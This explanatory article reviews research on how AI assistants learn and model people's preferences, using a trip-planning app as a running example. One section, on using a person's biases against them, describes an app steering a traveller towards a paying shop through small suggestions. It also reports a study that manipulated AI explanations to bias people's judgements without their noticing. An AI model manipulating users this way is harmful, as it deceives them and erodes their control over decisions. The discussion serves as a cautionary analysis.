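People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

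This shows that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from real people's actions and let them correct it. But the players didn't have to decide what they wanted, because the game displayed the finished house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant also didn't try to separate anyone's biases from their goal. It learned typical human behaviour from 18 recorded sessions with five people. Helping someone design their own house would be a much harder test, because they might see a wall the assistant had built too high and decide to keep it.

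### Do people reject bad advice?

Advice protects people only if they reject bad suggestions, and there is some evidence that they often don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discuss five of them with a chatbot, and then answer again. The chatbot argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it.

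When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. A traveller planning a trip gets no such feedback, because they find out whether a suggestion was good only when they take the trip.

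The comparison with De Peuter and Kaski's assistant is imperfect. The researchers chose questions that people found difficult, whereas travellers know something about their own tastes and may be harder to persuade. Conversations were also much more persuasive than one-line hints, which are closer to the advice the simulated travellers received. A planning app that argued for its suggestions might lead people to accept more of them, including bad ones.

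Some people don't want suggestions. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an assistant that made recommendations with one that responded to people's own reasoning. Eleven participants preferred the assistant that made recommendations, and ten preferred the one that responded to their reasoning. Some felt that immediate recommendations excluded them from the decision, while others found the feedback on their reasoning too general to act on. De Peuter and Kaski say their framework could include advice that guides a person's thinking without naming an action, but they tested only recommended actions.

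### Using a person's biases against them

De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with a very accurate user model could weaken a person's control, for example by exploiting their biases. Suppose a shop pays the planning app's developer to send it customers. An anchored traveller whose route is two kilometres from the shop would refuse to go there directly. The app could suggest a viewpoint 500 metres away, then a café 500 metres further on, then a park, until the shop is close to the route. The traveller can refuse each suggestion but may not notice that together they lead towards the shop.

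An assistant could use the same steps to serve the traveller's goal instead of the shop's, such as by bringing them to a gallery they would love. Something similar happened in the day-trip test, without any bad intent. The version that could change the trip directly added sights before making its first suggestion. This brought more of the remaining sights within 500 metres, so anchored people accepted more of its early advice.

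Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this danger on real people. Participants made judgements, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with the help of an AI system's prediction and an explanation of which facts had influenced it. Li and Yin trained a simple model on data from 42 to 80 people per task to predict how people would respond, then used it to rewrite the explanations while leaving the AI system's predictions unchanged.

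The model predicted people's decisions with only 65% to 79% accuracy, but that was enough to influence them. When the researchers used it to help people, decisions improved in most of the four tasks. When they used it to create bias, for example by nudging people to judge that men had high incomes and women low ones, decisions became significantly less fair. Participants made every final decision themselves and generally noticed nothing wrong with the explanations.

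## What would it take to use such models in practice?

Li and Yin needed only a rough model of people's behaviour to sway them. Learning what one person wants is harder, because a system has to separate that person's goal from their biases and from changes in the goal. Developers must therefore supply what critics say preference learning lacks.

| Requirement | In the planning app | What happens without it |
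|---|---|---|
| A family of possible goals | Weights for cost, quiet, walking distance and so on | The app can't represent a traveller who cares about something else |
| A family of possible biases | Anchoring to the current route, or a lean towards the first trip shown | The app mistakes a bias for a taste |
| A rule for change | How quickly old answers lose weight, or what signals a new goal | A traveller who changes their mind looks careless |
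| Questions that separate these explanations | The same pair in both orders, or a quiet trip that is also expensive | More answers make the app surer without making it right |
| Enough answers | As many as the goal needs and the traveller will tolerate | The app acts on a guess |
| Fast inference | A new suggestion within a second or two | The traveller moves on before it arrives |
| A way to notice failure | A running comparison of predictions with what the traveller does | The app treats every surprise as noise |

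*Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* requires less of the user model itself. The model has to generate the designer's behaviour in every kind of interaction the assistant offers, but it can be useful without being perfect.

The requirements conflict. Each bias a developer adds to the model is another possible explanation for the same answers, so the app needs more answers, more varied questions and more computing time. A bias is worth modelling only if allowing for it could change what the app recommends.

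### How many answers does a goal need?

Suppose the traveller's goal consists of 20 weights, and the app has to place each one on a scale with 16 levels. Identifying one of 16 levels takes 4 bits of information, so identifying the whole goal takes 80 bits. If the traveller's answers always matched their goal, each choice between two trips would provide at most 1 bit, and 80 choices might be enough.

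A traveller who is right 73% of the time provides much less. After each answer, the app still has this much uncertainty about which trip is really better:

−0.73 × log₂(0.73) − 0.27 × log₂(0.27) = 0.84 bits

The answer therefore carries at most 0.16 bits, so the app needs at least 80 / 0.16, or about 500, answers. Even this minimum assumes every question splits the remaining possible goals evenly, which real questions seldom do. *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* also warns that a non-trivial goal can take hundreds of questions.

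At 95% reliability, an answer carries up to 0.71 bits and the minimum falls to about 112 answers. But the app can't raise reliability just by asking easier questions, because an answer it can already predict gives it no new information. Modelling five possible biases with four strengths each would take another 10 bits, or about 63 more answers at 73% reliability. If the goal also changes, some answers go out of date while the app is still collecting the rest.

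The same calculation gives much smaller numbers when the app starts with some knowledge or has less to learn.

| What the app has to learn | Bits | Fewest answers at 73% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weights with 16 levels each | 80 | About 500 |
| 20 weights that a prior has narrowed to 4 levels each | 40 | About 250 |
| 6 weights on patterns of taste learned from other people | 24 | About 150 |
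| Which of 16 trips is best | 4 | About 25 |
| Any one of the best four of those trips | 2 | About 13 |

A prior can rule out unlikely goals from the start, such as wanting a four-hour drive on a day trip. Pooled data also show which tastes tend to occur together. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) treats each person's reward function as a weighted mix of a few base functions learned from many users, so a new user's answers only have to determine the weights. On one dataset, using more than six base functions brought little improvement.

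The researchers tested this with 28 volunteers, who each chose between two chatbot responses 30 times. The system learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, volunteers chose between a personalised response and GPT-4o's ordinary one, and they preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Fifteen choices provide at most 15 bits of information, which is too little to determine even six weights to 4 bits each (24 bits in total). A rough estimate of each person's preferences was evidently enough to improve the responses. In a separate test, 15 questions chosen to reduce uncertainty worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

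Pooling can't produce a mix that fits a traveller whose taste nobody in the pool shares. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) concludes from its user study that learning from a population can find common kinds of preference, such as how much autonomy an assistant should have, but can't fully determine how each user wants them applied. Stanford's chapter *Whose?* adds that choosing questions only for the information they yield can leave some groups under-represented in the pool, so it recommends sampling each group separately and monitoring how well the system serves each one. Pooling also doesn't correct biases. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a similar shared model but still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula to turn rewards into choices.

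Richer answers can also save time. In the user study for *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing whole groups and one for comparing pairs. The policies trained from group comparisons earned 60.9% more reward on average and did better in seven of ten sessions.

The biggest saving in the table comes from learning only what the decision requires. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) chooses which pair of options to ask about by the expected utility of the better option in each pair. Suppose the app estimates the utility of two coach tours at about 2 each and two coastal walks at about 6 each. The difference between the tours is much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3, compared with 1 for the walks. The better tour then has an expected utility of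 about 3.2 and the better walk about 6.4, so the app asks about the walks. Its estimates for the tours remain uncertain, which does no harm if the traveller won't be taking one.

### What pooling costs when people disagree

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, measured how much professional designers agree on design preferences. Twenty designers each compared the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25.

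Much of the disagreement looks like a matter of taste. When thirteen of the designers explained their choices on 106 closely split pairs, some liked light themes and others dark ones, and some wanted calm, sparse screens while others wanted more options in view. Agreement also varied by type of screen, averaging 72% for forms but only 54–57% for types such as login pages and media players.

A pooled model gives everyone the same answer, so disagreement limits its accuracy. Given the 62.4% figure, even a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match these designers' individual choices at most about 77% of the time. The models Peng and colleagues tested fell far short of that limit.

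| Model | Training comparisons | Predicted the preferred screen | Also predicted how strong the preference was |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per designer | 360 each | 60.2% | 34.4% |
| One model for everyone, small sample | 360 | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| One model for everyone, all the data | 7,200 | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 without examples | None | 57.7% | 31.4% |

A model trained on 360 of a designer's own answers predicted which screen that designer would pick better than one trained on 7,200 answers from the whole group, but by less than three percentage points. The pooled model did better when it also had to predict how strong the preference was. Most of the error must come from something other than pooling, such as how poorly the models represent visual design. Designers may also contradict themselves. Peng and colleagues saw some of them change an answer while deciding, but nobody judged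 the same pair twice, so the data don't show how accurate a perfect personal model could be.

Each designer spent about 90 minutes on the 600 comparisons. That might be reasonable for a tool they will use every day, but hardly for a one-time task such as planning a Saturday.

### Detecting influences nobody recorded

The DesignPref data record who gave each answer. Developers often don't have this information, and they rarely know whether an annotator was tired or had a different objective in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the model. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another option. This order can differ from ranking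 by average utility.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grant information has a utility of 10 for the 20% of users who need it and 0 for the rest, while some other content has a utility of 1 for the well-off users and 0 for the others. The grant information has the higher average utility, 2 against 0.8, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

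Distributional preference learning estimates a spread of utilities for each option as well as an average. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An option that sometimes beats excellent rivals and sometimes loses to poor ones gets a large σ. The researchers then calculate

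r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

An r² near 1 means that the recorded features explain almost all the variation in utility. On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined r² showed that the data mixed objectives, although nobody had labelled which objective each annotator was using.

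The planning app's developer could run the same test on answers from phones and from computers. If r² fell sharply when the two sets were combined, some unrecorded difference would be affecting the answers. The developer couldn't tell from r² whether people on phones want different trips or just see smaller photographs.

The method is less useful for single questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested it on two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. The 2023 method would rank a pair that strongly divided the annotators as more divisive than one that didn't only 55–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 58–65% by training versions on fuller records of the annotators' ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a newer model whose predictions can have several peaks, one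 for each cluster of opinion. Such predictions were more common where annotators disagreed more. Developers can use these warnings to decide which examples to read and which annotators to question.

### How to check a user model

A developer can first test the system on simulated people whose goals and biases are known, to see whether it recovers them. If it doesn't, the questions or the amount of data are inadequate, and real people are unlikely to be easier. Success is weaker evidence, because simulated people usually behave as the model assumes, as they did in De Peuter and Kaski's tests. A tougher test would include simulated people who behave differently.

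Real people can take part in the same kind of test if researchers assign the goal. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), the instructions defined a true reward function, participants answered six preference questions per task, and the researchers compared the inferred rewards with the true ones. The answers in such a test include real human error, but, as in the Minecraft test, participants don't have to work out what they want.

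A developer can test a model on choices held back from it without knowing the person's goal. This test exposes a model that has merely memorised its data, but not a bias that affects all the answers. If the traveller always leans towards the prettier photograph, a model that wrongly attributes this to a love of scenery will still predict the held-back choices well. Swapping the photographs before the test would reveal more.

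Repeating questions shows how accurately a model could predict the traveller's answers. If the traveller gives the same answer 82% of the time when a question is repeated, and the reversals are random, no model can predict more than about 90% of the answers. A model that already predicts 88% can therefore improve only slightly. Repeating questions would not reveal a stable bias, because it would affect the answer in the same way each time.

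None of this shows that a user model helps anyone. To test that, a developer has to randomly assign real users to the user model, a simple model or no assistance, and compare the results. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) argues that aligning models with people's preferences is different from helping them, so the planning app should record missed trains and abandoned trips as well as ratings.

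A developer can also ask people later whether they stand by the result, though the answer may depend on when they are asked. A traveller might resent an early start when asked that evening but be glad of it a month later. Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement at a single time chosen in advance, but note that a developer could require it over a whole period instead. They also acknowledge that deciding how to ask, and which parts of the experience to ask about, involves value judgements. Asking later can reveal regrets that a rating on the day would miss, but it can't rule out that the system changed what the person approves of.

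### Simulating a person fast enough

Checks can run overnight, but a suggestion has to arrive while the traveller is still looking at the map. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant ran hundreds of thousands of simulations for each suggestion. At a millisecond each, 200,000 simulations would take more than three minutes. Simulating the traveller's own planning adds more computation. Someone who considers 100 changes and looks two steps ahead has about 10,000 sequences to compare, and the assistant may have to repeat this comparison inside every simulation. In 2021, *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* listed real-time planning as an open problem for this reason.

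One solution is to do the slow work in advance, as neural approximations of choice models do. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this for film recommendations that respond to written requests. They collected 220,000 simulated judgements and trained a faster model to imitate them, because asking a language model to judge every film against every new request would be far too slow. Each new request then needs only one language-model computation, which turns it into a list of numbers, and some simple arithmetic. However, any such shortcut may fail for people or options unlike those in its training data.

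Assistants also save time by tracking a limited set of possible users. Twenty weights with 16 levels each allow about 10²⁴ goals, so the set may contain nobody who resembles the real traveller. The app can detect this by checking its own predictions. Suppose it predicts that the traveller will accept 80% of its suggestions, and they accept three of the first ten. If the model were right, a result that low would occur less than once in 1,000 sessions. The app should then track a wider range of possible users, or ask the traveller what they want instead of guessing.

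### Cheaper ways to find out what someone wants

Asking people what they want is often easier than inferring it. A designer in the virtual-reality experiment wanted a smaller gap between vibration and contact, and could have said so in one sentence. In LILO, a system built by Kobalczyk and colleagues, a language model asks the person questions and uses the replies to judge which of the results so far the person would prefer. Ordinary preferential Bayesian optimisation then learns from these judgements and picks the next designs to test. Because one remark about priorities applies to many pairs at once, a single message per round could outperform 8 to 16 direct comparisons. This advantage faded as the rounds continued.

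These tests replaced human participants with a second language model that worked from a written description of the true utility function. Its preferences were therefore fully specified, whereas real people may not know exactly what they want.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), fifty people made 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have AI help to draft. Afterwards they ranked urgency as the most important factor, but urgency had almost no relationship with their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort an email would take. Weighting the factors by people's own rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour.

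The gap is real but small. On average, people ranked effort almost as high as urgency, and the behavioural weights had the advantage of coming from the same set of choices. Shenfeld and colleagues found a larger difference on PRISM, with a language model as judge. Responses based on instructions users had written beat the standard responses 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for responses based on five comparisons. A sensible app would start from the traveller's stated preferences and correct them using the traveller's choices.

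People can also correct the app. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that shows Instagram and Facebook users a plain-language list of their inferred interests. Users can add or remove entries, and their edits override anything the system infers later. In a review by 393 users, about 88.5% of the interests were accurate. Of the entries people rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched without being interested, and 29% reflected passing interests. Users can fix these mistakes with a single tap, whereas a user model would need a theory of why people watch things they don't care about.

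The edits changed what Instagram users saw. On average, users received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway, but in a randomised test, turning off the system behind the edits reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched a declared interest, compared with 9.90% of the others, but spent 10% less time on each matching one. A developer who judged the feature by viewing time might conclude that users had asked for the wrong things.

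Carroll and colleagues tested such controls in a trial with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd and found that written requests increased people's sense of control and satisfaction without reducing engagement. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), the three people who saw their learned profiles recognised themselves in them and liked adjusting them with sliders. They wanted a single profile that they could tune for each task.

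However, a stored preference can affect answers in ways the user didn't intend. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested language models on 20 questions that called for a personal choice. With neutral stored information, at most 3% of the answers told the user what to do without explaining the trade-off. With a saved preference for short answers, 3% to 38% did, depending on the model. Someone who asks for brevity hasn't asked the assistant to decide for them, so an app should show where it applies each saved preference.

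An undo button is even simpler to provide, because the app doesn't have to work out why the traveller changed their mind. But people have to notice a mistake in time, and they may not use the option. Some participants in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* could switch to another plan partway through a task, and they often didn't. Undo is also less useful once the traveller has spent the day following the itinerary.

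### When is the simple model good enough?

A Bradley-Terry model with a fixed β and a fixed goal can be adequate for many ordinary decisions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given enough comparisons, the model ranks options by their average utility if the hidden influences are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. Shuffling the order of the trips helps meet this condition, but a decoy or a flattering photograph breaks it. They also proved that when the condition fails, no method can always recover the right ranking from comparisons alone.

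Small violations of the assumptions may not matter. Suppose biases add between 0 and 0.5 to the app's estimate of each trip's utility, and the estimates are otherwise accurate. The trip with the highest estimate is then at most 0.5 worse than the best one. With β set to 1, a traveller choosing between two trips that differ by 0.5 would pick the better one only 62% of the time, so a loss of that size would be close to the smallest that could be detected from their choices.

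The simple model works best when one person is choosing among familiar options in a short session, the app only has to find a good option, and the person can inspect and reverse the result. It is a poor choice for combining the preferences of people with opposing tastes, inferring goals from behaviour that depends on mistaken beliefs, or acting for months without asking the person again.

In doubtful cases, a developer can fit both a simple and a richer model to the same answers. If both models recommend the same trip, the extra modelling has made no difference to the traveller. If not, the app can show both trips, explain how they differ, and let the traveller choose.
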